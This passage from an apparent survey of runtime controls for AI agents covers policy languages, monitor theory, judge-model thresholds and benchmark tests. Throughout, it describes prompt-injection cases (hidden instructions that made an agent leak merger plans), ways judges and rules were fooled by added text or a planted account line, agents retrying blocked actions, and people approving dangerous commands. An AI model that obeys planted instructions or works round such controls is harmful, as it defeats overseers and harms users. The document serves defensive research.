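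With a single agent, however, the provenance rule is no more precise than the rule on order. The record is in the model's history, so every later message depends on it, including the harmless question. Palumbo and colleagues deliberately accept such extra arrows because a missing arrow would hide a real flow of data. A retailer could refine the rule with a function that compares the email's text with the record, since FORGE's version of Datalog can call outside functions. That would allow the harmless question and catch a copied address, but it would miss a reworded one, such as "the blue house opposite the station".

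Sistla and colleagues, whose monitor Tether attaches labels to files, make a related criticism of controls that keep only a history of events. Without lasting labels on the data, whoever writes a rule has to specify each copy from one file to another, so the rule covers only as many copies as they anticipated.

### Asking a model

Some controls use an AI model to answer questions about meaning, such as whether a phrase reveals where somebody lives or whether a customer really asked for a change. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes one called JevAct, in which ordinary code checks facts in the tools' records, such as dates and amounts, and a model called Kev answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. Kev returns a probability for each answer instead of text.

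JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or lower. Suppose the retailer's question is "Is this message free of customers' personal data?" If Kev gives "yes" a probability of 0.03, JevAct returns the email to the agent with an explanation. If Kev gives it 0.10, the email goes out, even though the model puts the chance of a leak at 90%. This threshold avoids interrupting the agent over weak suspicions. For an email that can't be recalled once sent, a retailer would probably want to send it only if "yes" reaches 0.95, and would have to accept more false alarms. Either threshold needs testing on real messages, because the model may not be right 95% of the time when it gives a probability of 95%.

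After the agent has revised a proposed change twice, JevAct also lets the next proposal through without a check, so that it can never block the agent indefinitely. This is reasonable for an agent that makes honest mistakes and can use a second opinion, but it means JevAct can't enforce a prohibition. Another weakness is that Kev, the judge model, reads the conversation and the tools' results, so an instruction planted in a document can reach it as well as the agent.

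A firm can limit this risk by combining model judgements with fixed rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that one Dogwood policy can test a call's inputs, the session's history and a score from a content filter. The retailer could use fixed rules to allow all internal email, and have a model judge only emails sent outside the company after the agent has read a record. The question about collection times would reach the courier, but an attacker who fooled the model would still get the address.

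### AARM's four classes of action

Errico's specification sorts actions by how much context can affect whether they are allowed. Some, such as deleting the production database, are always forbidden, and the engine blocks them whatever the justification. Others are allowed by default but denied in certain contexts. The retailer's leak is in this second group, because the agent may read records and send email but may not email the records' contents to an outsider.

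A third class is denied by default but allowed when the context justifies it. An agent normally may not delete database records, but a user who asks it to "clean up my test data" has given it a reason to. Depending on its confidence, the engine either allows the deletion or asks a person to approve it. This class is particularly risky because context loosens the rule, and an attacker may be able to supply that context. As one safeguard, LeanGuard never treats text in a tool's output as the customer's approval, and a real approval covers one exact action, once.

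The last class is deferred actions. In Errico's example, an agent starts changing credentials outside the usual maintenance hours, which may or may not be legitimate. The engine must defer an action when a rule requires information the session does not yet contain, when two rules of equal priority conflict, or when a confidence score, if the system has one, falls below a set level. Any action that depends on the deferred action's result must also wait. If no answer arrives in time, the engine denies the deferred action by default.

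### Measuring drift from the user's request

To judge whether an action fits its context, Errico proposes, as a recommendation rather than a requirement, measuring how far it has moved from what the user asked for. The method uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces to represent the meaning of a text. For the original request r₀ and the latest action aₙ, the distance is

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ)).

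The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, so a larger d means more drift. If d passes a threshold, the control can raise an alert, defer the action or ask a person.

Measuring how far an agent has moved from the user's request could catch one that strays from its task without any attacker. Errico describes a user who wants help preparing for a client meeting. The agent searches the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, looks up the competitor and ends up in confidential strategy documents. Each step has a plausible reason, and a rule-writer might not have listed those documents as off limits. The measured distance from "help me prepare for my meeting" could rise along the way, especially if it accumulates over several steps.

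The same measure is likely to miss the retailer's leak. If an employee asks the agent to arrange for a courier to collect something from a customer, an email giving the courier the customer's address is very close to the request. Two emails that differ only in the recipient's address can have almost the same embedding, even if one goes to a colleague and the other to a thief. The descriptions of the task and the action are also similar in the PocketOS case, where the agent was working on the company's staging environment and deleted what it took to be a staging volume. A necessary step can also look unrelated to the request. A request to "find out why invoices are late" may require a database command that shares no words or obvious meaning with it.

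Errico sets no universal threshold and recommends calibrating one on action sequences known to be harmless or malicious, but reports no test of the method. Until someone tests it, a high distance is a fair reason to review an action. An attacker can word an instruction to resemble the user's task, so a low distance is a poor reason to allow an action that the rules would otherwise deny.

### From a written policy to executable rules

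Most firms already have long documents that set out their rules in English. The usual way to convert these into formal rules is to have a language model write a draft, which is then checked. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines the errors in these drafts.

NOMOS works in four passes. The first splits the document into clauses. In the second, a language model turns each clause into candidate rules five times, and NOMOS later keeps only the candidates that a majority of the attempts agree on. The model has to choose each rule's conditions from a list of named ones that people have prepared, such as "the cabin is basic economy". The third pass uses ordinary code to check whether each rule can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't. The fourth writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

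Yu and colleagues tried this on the policies of the simulated airline and shop in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The airline's policy produced 79 candidate rules, 29 of which had structural faults, and the final set had 10 rules. The shop's policy produced 53 candidates, 7 of which had structural faults, and the final set had 5 rules. Many of the discarded candidates were merely duplicates.

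Each faulty rule sounds sensible. The shop's instructions said to authenticate the user first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have been served. The model also applied the airline's confirmation requirement to tools that only read information, so checking a flight's status would have needed the customer's approval. Other rules tested information that the tool does not receive. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

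A rule can pass all these checks and still mean the wrong thing. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time agents should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. In those that had ended well, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition was also attached to the tool that restores a suspended line, but it blocked none of the 44 calls to that tool, so they needed to remove it only from the payment request tool.

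With the finished rules in place, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads the airline policy's confirmation clause. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the airline agent without NOMOS broke the policy in 36.8% of calls. A rule can therefore be mistranslated because the original sentence has two reasonable meanings. The retailer's rule is also ambiguous, since it does not define "customer data" or specify whether a courier under contract counts as outside the firm.

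Repairs can also change what a rule means. On simulated tasks in the messaging service Slack, one rule checked for an unknown "recipient", but the relevant tools had no such field, so the rule never blocked anything. NOMOS replaced it with a broader rule against acting on any target the user had not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The loss was smaller in a simulated bank, where success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% and no attack moved money to the attacker's account. One task the agent failed there was paying a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

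Cedar's validator confirms that every name in a rule exists in the application's list of users, actions and attributes, as *AutoCedar* (2026) explains. This catches a misspelled tool name but not a rule that means the opposite of what was intended. AWS's service for translating English into Cedar also looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement in the document has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the document. None of these checks can supply a definition that the firm never wrote down. But AWS provides a mode that records each verdict without enforcing it, so a firm can at least see the effects of its rules before they do harm.

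### When rules conflict

A large policy will eventually contain one rule that permits an action and another that forbids it. Cedar always denies a request if any "forbid" rule matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one "permit" rule matches and denies it if none does. FORGE also gives denials precedence, but lets the deployer choose what happens when no rule applies. LeanGuard allows an action only if at least one permit is satisfied, every applicable requirement is met, no prohibition applies and the evaluation produces no errors. Rego has no built-in order of precedence between "allow" and "deny", so the policy author must write one.

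When denials always override permits, nobody can weaken a prohibition by adding a permit elsewhere. Sistla and colleagues proved for Tether that the order of the rules doesn't matter either. However, exceptions must go inside the prohibition. If the retailer wants to send customers their own details, a separate rule that permits such emails will have no effect. Whoever writes the rules has to change the original one so that it forbids outside emails with customer data *unless* the recipient is that customer.

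The rule that permits refunds below $500 does not permit larger ones, but it does not forbid them either. If a colleague later adds a rule that permits managers' agents to process any refund, those agents can exceed $500. A firm that wants $500 to be the maximum has to write it as a prohibition.

Errico instead gives each rule a numerical priority. The sample rule against emailing outsiders after reading personal data has priority 100, and the one against deleting a database has 1,000. Exceptions are easy to add, because a more specific rule can outrank a general one. But a carelessly written permission with a high priority can also override a prohibition, so reviewers need to check the priorities as carefully as the rules.

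NOMOS takes a riskier approach when two rules require contradictory conditions for the same tool, such as an order that is both pending and delivered. No call could satisfy both rules, so on τ²-bench, NOMOS detaches them from that tool when it loads the policy. The agent can then keep working, but neither rule protects the tool, so someone should correct the policy before the agent goes into use.

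## What can such a control guarantee, and what is beyond it?

A rule can be well translated and free of conflicts, yet still be impossible to enforce. A control decides while the agent is working, so its decisions can depend on what the agent has already done but not on what it will do next. Computer scientists worked out the consequences for ordinary programs in the early 2000s, and much of their theory also applies to agents.

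### Stopping a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. One example rule forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its monitor starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has no permitted move for a send, so the monitor halts the program if it attempts one. The strict version of the retailer's rule is the same, with "customer record" in place of "file" and "email to an outside address" in place of "send".

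Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. Formally, a set P of permitted runs is a safety property when every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in P. The strict email rule qualifies, because nothing the agent does after sending the email can undo the violation.

The monitor cannot enforce the rule "a customer who pays must eventually receive the service". While the customer is waiting, the service may still arrive, so the monitor can never establish a violation. Halting the program would only prevent delivery. The monitor can enforce a weaker rule, that after payment the seller does nothing except deliver, but a seller who stops working obeys that rule. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same gap in controls for agents, which can block unsafe actions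 without ensuring that the agent completes its task safely.

A control that works by halting the agent cannot enforce every safety property. The rule "Answer every complaint within 24 hours" is violated at a definite moment, but halting the agent does not prevent the violation, because the deadline still passes. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a limit counted in program steps, since a halted program takes no more steps.

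Rules about information are harder still to enforce. Suppose the retailer's agent has read a customer's order and asks the courier to bring a large van. Whether this reveals something about the order depends on whether the agent would have asked for a small van if the order had been different, which can't be determined from the run that took place. A monitor can therefore only enforce a stricter rule, which prevents leaks but also blocks some harmless messages. This partly explains why the question about collection times is so hard to let through. Better wording can reduce unnecessary blocking, but can't eliminate it if "customer data" includes everything a reader could infer from an email.

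### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. It requires a monitor to be sound, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could satisfy most rules by blocking everything.

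One of their examples is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit. This is not a safety property, because a run with no audit so far can still include one later. An edit automaton enforces the rule by suppressing each action while reporting to the program that it succeeded. When the program requests the audit, the automaton carries out the suppressed actions and the audit in order. If the program never requests the audit, none of its actions take effect, which the rule allows.

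Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every renewal property, provided that a computer can check it on finite runs and that doing nothing satisfies it. In a renewal property, an endless run is permitted exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are permitted. Renewal properties include every safety property and rules about transactions that must be completed as a whole. However, an edit automaton cannot enforce the rule that an agent must eventually close every complaint it opens. An agent that always opens the next complaint before closing the last obeys this rule, but once it has opened the first complaint, at least one is always open, so the automaton would wait forever for a point at which it could release the agent's actions.

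A monitor that holds actions back must also make them appear to the program to have succeeded. It cannot do this for an email if the program must receive a reply before the monitor decides whether to send it. This is easier with files, and the monitor Tether holds back changes to them in a similar way.

### What changes with agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) lists four features of agents that strain this theory. A policy may depend on a question that a control can answer wrongly, such as whether an email contains personal information. An action's effects may be irreversible. Actions carry data with no fixed limit on its possible values, such as a recipient or an amount. Untrusted text can steer what the agent proposes. The paper addresses these features in separate theorems, and no single result covers all four.

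The control in Ray's model is a gate that allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. Ray first assumes that the gate receives a true answer to every yes-or-no question, or predicate, in the policy. Under that assumption, the gate can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can track, without interfering with any run that obeys them.

Common business rules need little memory. The Cedar refund rule limited the size of each refund but not the total. To limit each customer's refunds to $500 a day, a gate can keep a running total *s* for each customer and day. When the agent proposes a refund of *v*, the gate blocks it if *s* + *v* > 500 and otherwise adds *v* to *s*. After refunds of $300 and $150, it would allow another $50 but block $100. The gate needs only one total per customer per day, though the number of customers may be unlimited. It also needs a trustworthy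 clock.

Irreversible effects make a gate weaker than an edit automaton. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide on the payment immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks it, it may interfere with a run that would have obeyed the rule. Replacing the payment with another action does not solve the problem, although replacements can make a gate less disruptive. Ray extends the result to human approval only by assuming that the person never approves a bad action.

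A firm also cannot always check in advance whether a set of rules could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can determine this in every case if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. A program can always find the answer in a more restricted language, where counters only go up and rules compare them with fixed numbers. That language can express spending limits, sign-in requirements and a ban on sending anything after a user withdraws access.

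### A guarantee for every run and a bound on risk

Ray uses "certified" for two different guarantees. The limit on refunds holds in every run, whatever the agent attempts, as long as the totals and the clock are right. When an AI model has to judge whether an email contains personal information, the guarantee is only a statistical bound on how often the control will fail.

Such a judge scores how suspicious each action is, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more permitted actions. Ray applies a classical result by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson: for any given rate of missed violations, the available information sets a minimum rate of false blocks, and no combination of judges using the same information can go below it. The retailer might therefore gain more from giving the judge the customer's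 record than from asking a second model about the same email.

To choose the threshold, the retailer would collect *n* examples of emails that break its rule and have the judge score them. If it wants at most a share δ of sessions to contain a leak, and a session has up to *H* steps, Ray's method takes the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, where

k = ⌊(n + 1) δ / H⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. With 100 examples, a target of 5% and one step per session, *k* is 5, so the gate blocks anything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example. With ten steps per session, *k* is 0, and the method blocks every action. The retailer would need at least 199 examples to avoid this. Blocking everything satisfies the bound, but Ray rightly calls such a certificate vacuous.

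The bound is an average over sessions and over possible sets of examples. A 5% bound allows for as many as 500 leaking sessions in 10,000, though the number would be much lower if the agent seldom attempted a leak. The bound also assumes that future violations resemble the examples, and an attacker has good reason to make them differ. If an attacker can raise the chance of a miss at each step by at most η, the bound becomes δ + *H*η. An increase of two percentage points per step would raise the retailer's bound from 5% to 25% over ten steps. In Ray's tests, one short addition to the text raised the miss rates of eight of eleven judges by between 20 and 60 points, enough to push the bound for a ten-step session above 100% and make it useless. The addition would not affect the refund limit, which does not depend on a judge.

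### The price in usefulness

Ray used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents encounter planted instructions, to measure the trade-off between stopping attacks and completing tasks. A small model acted as the agent in 949 runs without a gate and 949 with each of two gates. The stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but 30 attacks still succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance.

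On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the stricter gate reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3% without preventing any successful attacks. The models in this simulation are much weaker than the ones companies now use, and the percentages should not be applied to current products. But the trade-off between missed attacks and false blocks exists for any judge that makes mistakes.

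Blocking can also change what the agent does next. In a separate comparison of 389 pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 only with it. After a block, an agent may stop safely or attempt a different violation, and a firm that tests a judge only on recordings of runs without a gate can't tell which it will do.

### The conditions behind any guarantee

Both kinds of guarantee hold only if all relevant actions pass through the control, the facts it receives are true, the rules match what the firm intended, and the agent cannot alter the control or its rules.

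The retailer's control might check every email but not the documents the agent shares with the courier, so an address in a shared document would leave the firm unchecked. Schneider warned in 2000 that a ban on sending works only if the rule's definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, including those hidden deep in the program. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed specification for high-risk actions, distinguishes what a specification can require from what a particular installation achieves. The specification can require a valid permit for each action that goes through the control, but only an examination of the retailer's own systems can establish that no action can bypass it.

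Counting the routes is difficult even for a control's developer. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a control built into an operating system, withdraws an earlier claim that the control covered all 123 routes. A new measurement in July 2026 found 59 routes, 43 of them covered. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proposes making omissions less dangerous by having the operating system block every connection that does not go through the control. A tool that developers forgot to connect to the control then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the outside world, and someone can fix it.

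A control that covers every route can still fail if it relies on false information. LeanGuard denies calls when a label is missing, but that would not help the retailer if its database wrongly labelled a customer record as public. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) says a firm should not trust a source that outsiders can write to, such as a calendar that accepts their invitations. It also warns about memory that persists between sessions, since an agent could store an address in one conversation and retrieve it in another, where a rule limited to the first would no longer apply.

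Facts can also become outdated. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) considers an agent that can delete or send messages while a tool is reading the same mailbox, making the tool's description of the mailbox inaccurate. In the retailer's case, the control might approve a draft email that another process then changes before it is sent.

A mathematical proof guarantees a control's behaviour only if the facts it assumes are true. Sistla and colleagues proved properties of Tether's policy engine, but these guarantees depend on Tether correctly translating system calls into actions such as "copy" and "upload". They checked that translation by fuzzing, running it on many automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing can find errors but cannot prove that there are none.

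A control with complete coverage and true facts will still enforce a wrong rule. Suppose the retailer's policy protects the customer table, but employees also type addresses into the notes on orders. The control would let the agent email those notes to the courier, because the policy permits it. Palumbo and colleagues state that enforcement cannot recover a condition the policy's author left out. Tether lets an author state a broader goal, such as no network access after reading a sensitive file, and prove that the policy meets it. That can expose a gap in the rules, but someone still has to choose the goal and mark the order notes as sensitive.

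The last condition fails if the retailer keeps its list of approved recipients in a document that the agent edits as part of its normal work. The agent could then change a verdict without touching the control's software. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any policy that authorises changes to the policy itself or to the components that enforce it. Tether relies on many such components, including the operating system's kernel, the software that records system calls, the temporary file layer, the network proxy and the compiler. Anderson's third requirement is that the control can be tested completely, but this is far more software than anyone could test completely, and the proofs cover only part of it.

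None of these conditions requires the agent to behave well. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) presents a proof that holds even if an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour in the model or the model deliberately breaks its rules. But the proof covers only the effects it models, which are network traffic, file access and program execution. An agent can still do harm through actions that every rule permits, such as sending a colleague false stock figures in an ordinary internal email. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal control can prevent attacks that lie purely in the meaning of permitted actions without making the agent less useful.

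## How well do these controls work when tested?

Tests of runtime controls usually run the same agent with and without the control, then count how many forbidden actions take effect and how many tasks the agent completes. In the tests so far, the strictest controls stopped nearly every tool call that their rules forbade. Their effect on ordinary work varied far more, from clearly improving task completion to making the agent fail most tasks.

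### Customer-service tasks

Many of these tests use τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark from which NOMOS took its airline and shop policies. An AI model plays the customer, and the benchmark then checks whether the company's database is in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE, their control with provenance rules, on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and each attempted every task four times. Their instructions included the written policy whether or not FORGE was running. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks.

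With FORGE, GPT-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 model-task pairs (three models on 50 tasks each). The success rate in those 33 pairs rose by 31.1 percentage points, enough to account for the whole gain on the airline tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues also tried FORGE on a drug-safety system, in which several GPT-4.1 agents search a US government database of drug labels for links between drugs and health problems. An agent must get a supervisor's approval before it searches. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised searches. With FORGE they made none, and the system still gave the right answer in all 15 runs. The agents kept attempting unauthorised searches, but after FORGE blocked each one, they could request approval and try again. This is close to the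 easiest case for a control, because one extra step makes the forbidden action permissible.

### Why blocking can raise success

An agent can complete more tasks when a control blocks some of its actions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, trace this to the tools in τ²-bench's airline domain, which carry out any correctly formatted request, even one that the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a booking that the customer has no right to cancel, the tool reports success and the agent carries on, but the database is now wrong and the task has failed. Silent errors of this kind made up 78% of the failures of GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. When a control blocks the forbidden action, the agent is told why and can try something else.

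Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks, such as whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A larger repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The chance of solving a task on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated the GPT-5.2 test.

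The individual checks differed greatly in quality. In an audit, the cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. A firm that measured only overall success would have kept both checks, so firms should audit each check's blocks separately.

Extra checks add little where the tools already reject forbidden requests, as many of τ²-bench's retail tools do. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the extra checks. The drop could be due to chance, and it came largely from a programming mistake in one check. The retail tools' built-in refusals may also explain why FORGE helped so little there.

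Blocking also doesn't help if the agent can't find a permitted alternative. On one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept hitting the same block and failed all five attempts. Sankar and colleagues studied what happens after a block by running LeanGuard, their control with formally verified rules, on five of Alibaba's Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. On τ²-bench, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data when LeanGuard was off, and none when it was on. However, average success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not run. When LeanGuard also returned the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, and the remaining difference from 72.7% could be due to chance.

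Even with hints, the agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action in only 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% without hints. (Some of the actions were ones no agent should have completed.) Sankar and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches for a small change that would make a blocked call permissible, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found one for 88 of the 252 blocks caused by a wrong value, typically in two milliseconds. They ran the program on recordings, so no agent has yet received its suggestions.

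### Checks made by a model

With JevAct, the mix of code and judge model from *Think Before You Act*, all eight agents solved a larger share of τ²-bench's telephone-company tasks in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%. Agents fail these tasks mainly by giving up too early, and JevAct sends them back if they try to pass the customer to a human before finishing the required troubleshooting. JevAct may therefore have helped more by making agents persist than by preventing violations. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. On the airline tasks, four of six agents improved by the same measure and two got worse.

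The second chance that an agent gets after an objection might help even if the objection were baseless. The paper tests this with a placebo that objects once to every change the agent proposes, without checking anything. In a single run of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results were:

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No control | 50.0% |
| Placebo | 50.0% |
| Model's questions only | 57.1% |
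| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Code and model together | 72.0% |

For GPT-4.1, the content of the check mattered, and most of the improvement came from ordinary code. But with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the placebo helped as much as the full control. Few other studies include a placebo, so some of the gains they report may come from making the agent reconsider.

The judge model also answers only the questions that JevAct gives it. Of 101 incorrect calls, 42 passed every question because the questions covered the company's policy but not the customer's request.

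### Planted instructions

Attacks are a harder test, because the agent may be working towards the attacker's goal. In a small first example, Palumbo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini summarise a document containing hidden instructions. Although its prompt warned it against leaking data, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. FORGE blocked the leak every time, and the agent still completed a harmless version of the task.

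They then used AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that Ray also used. They ran GPT-4o five times on the full set of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks with planted instructions. Every agent in the comparison below has a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added control | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
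|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Filter that limits the available tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE with strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The filter uses a model to pick which tools the agent may call, based on the user's request. The strict rules forbid any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, which blocks much normal work. The provenance rules depend on whether the user requested the action and where its target came from, so the agent can still act after reading an email from a stranger.

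Both sets of rules bring attack success below 1%. Compared with the filter, FORGE's provenance rules prevent about two more successful attacks in every hundred attempts, but the agent completes about eleven fewer ordinary tasks in every hundred. That could be worthwhile for an agent that makes bank transfers, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

Sankar and colleagues found an even steeper trade-off on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in several industries. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks, which address the agent itself, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect attacks, which reach it through material it reads, from 22.3% to 3.8%. But success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents had permission only to read data and many tasks required them to change it. The telecom tasks seldom required changes, and the success rate on them stayed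 at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Part of the protection came from limiting agents to reading data, and Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up overstates the protection a normal deployment would get.

Neither LeanGuard nor FORGE checked the agent's written answers in these tests. With LeanGuard, attacks whose harm lay in the answer itself still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without it. The few attacks that still worked against FORGE also took effect in the agent's final message.

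### Delay and cost

Checking a rule takes very little time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE typically returned a verdict in less than a millisecond. Blocks cause longer delays because the agent has to process the refusal, reason again and often make further calls.

| Task | Average time without FORGE | With FORGE | Average cost without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | $0.257 | $0.266 |
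| Retail | 63.8 s | 63.6 s | $0.256 | $0.261 |
| Drug safety | 59.4 s | 67.3 s | $0.059 | $0.071 |

On the AgentDojo tasks, where blocks were more common, the average run took 5.9 seconds without FORGE, 7.7 with the provenance rules and 10.2 with the strict ones.

A model-based check adds the cost of running a judge model. JevAct's specialised judge cost about $0.0017 per airline task. GPT-4.1 cost $0.0231 in the same role, nearly fourteen times as much, and the agents did no better with it. The airline conversations in the FORGE study cost about $0.26 each, so even GPT-4.1 would be a modest addition.

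### Wrong blocks

Success rates can hide wrong blocks, because a blocked agent may find another way to finish the task. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) counted wrong blocks directly by applying five general rules to recordings of earlier AgentDojo runs. Each rule required approval before a type of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few runs, the true rate for harmless runs could plausibly be from 22% to 38%.

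In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, since making payments is a large part of what a banking agent does. Part of the reason is also that every AgentDojo run contains just one user message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. A rule against paying without approval therefore prohibits all payments in these runs. This makes the 29.3% figure a poor estimate of what a firm with a working approval process would experience, but it does show what happens when a general rule is applied to an agent that has no way to satisfy it.

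A more specific rule was better at telling attacks from harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on payments with one that flags only payments to accounts that had not appeared in the customer's records. It flagged 24.0% of harmless banking runs, down from 44.0%, and 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. But the rule accepted any text formatted like an account record. When the researchers planted one such line naming the attacker's account, the rule let through 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed it to accept an account only if it came from a lookup that the agent had really made. This stopped the trick without adding false alarms or missing any more of the original attacks.

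Wrong blocks can also result from a check that is too sensitive to change. Suppose an agent reads that a copy of some data has passed validation and decides to put it into use. Before the command arrives, somebody may add an audit note to the record, which makes no difference, or mark the validation as failed, which makes the action unsafe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, staged both kinds of change for sixteen operations on a real database and compared three checks:

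| The check blocks if | Unsafe actions let through in the main test | Safe actions blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| The record has changed | 0% | 80% |
| The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% | 0% |

The 80% rate of wrong blocks partly reflects the test's design. Four-fifths of the harmless changes were to the record, and the check on the record blocked the action after all of those but after no other harmless change. A firm whose records seldom change would have far fewer wrong blocks.

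The check on conditions covers only the conditions its author listed, though it looks perfect here. When Zheng and colleagues added five unlisted dangers, such as an expired approval, the check missed all five. The cruder check on the record caught three of them simply because the record had changed. A crude check therefore offers some protection against dangers nobody foresaw.

The content of the refusal notice also affected how often agents retried. In a separate experiment with four small models, where retrying after the block was always unsafe, agents retried in 48.2% of cases when the notice contained only a version-change message and a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried in 1.6% of cases when it contained the failed condition and the current value. A control should still block retries, since the clearer notice did not prevent all of them.

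### Asking a person

Many controls send doubtful actions to a person for approval, which helps only if that person reads the request. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users approve requests without reading them, since most are probably for safe commands that a careful reader would also approve.

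In a more telling experiment, Anthropic presented 1,053 paid testers with a dangerous command during coding sessions, as if it were a routine request. According to the website Hyrax, 143 of them, or 13.6%, blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many requests. But fatigue can't explain why testers let through more than four-fifths of the commands even near the start.

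Part of the trouble may be that a command often gives no clue to its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run anything in the script. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the request did not make the effect clear, and some reports involved both. These are reports of failures, so they cannot show how often approval works. Users do seem to read some things, since Hyrax also reports that they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and a plan is usually easier to follow than a command.

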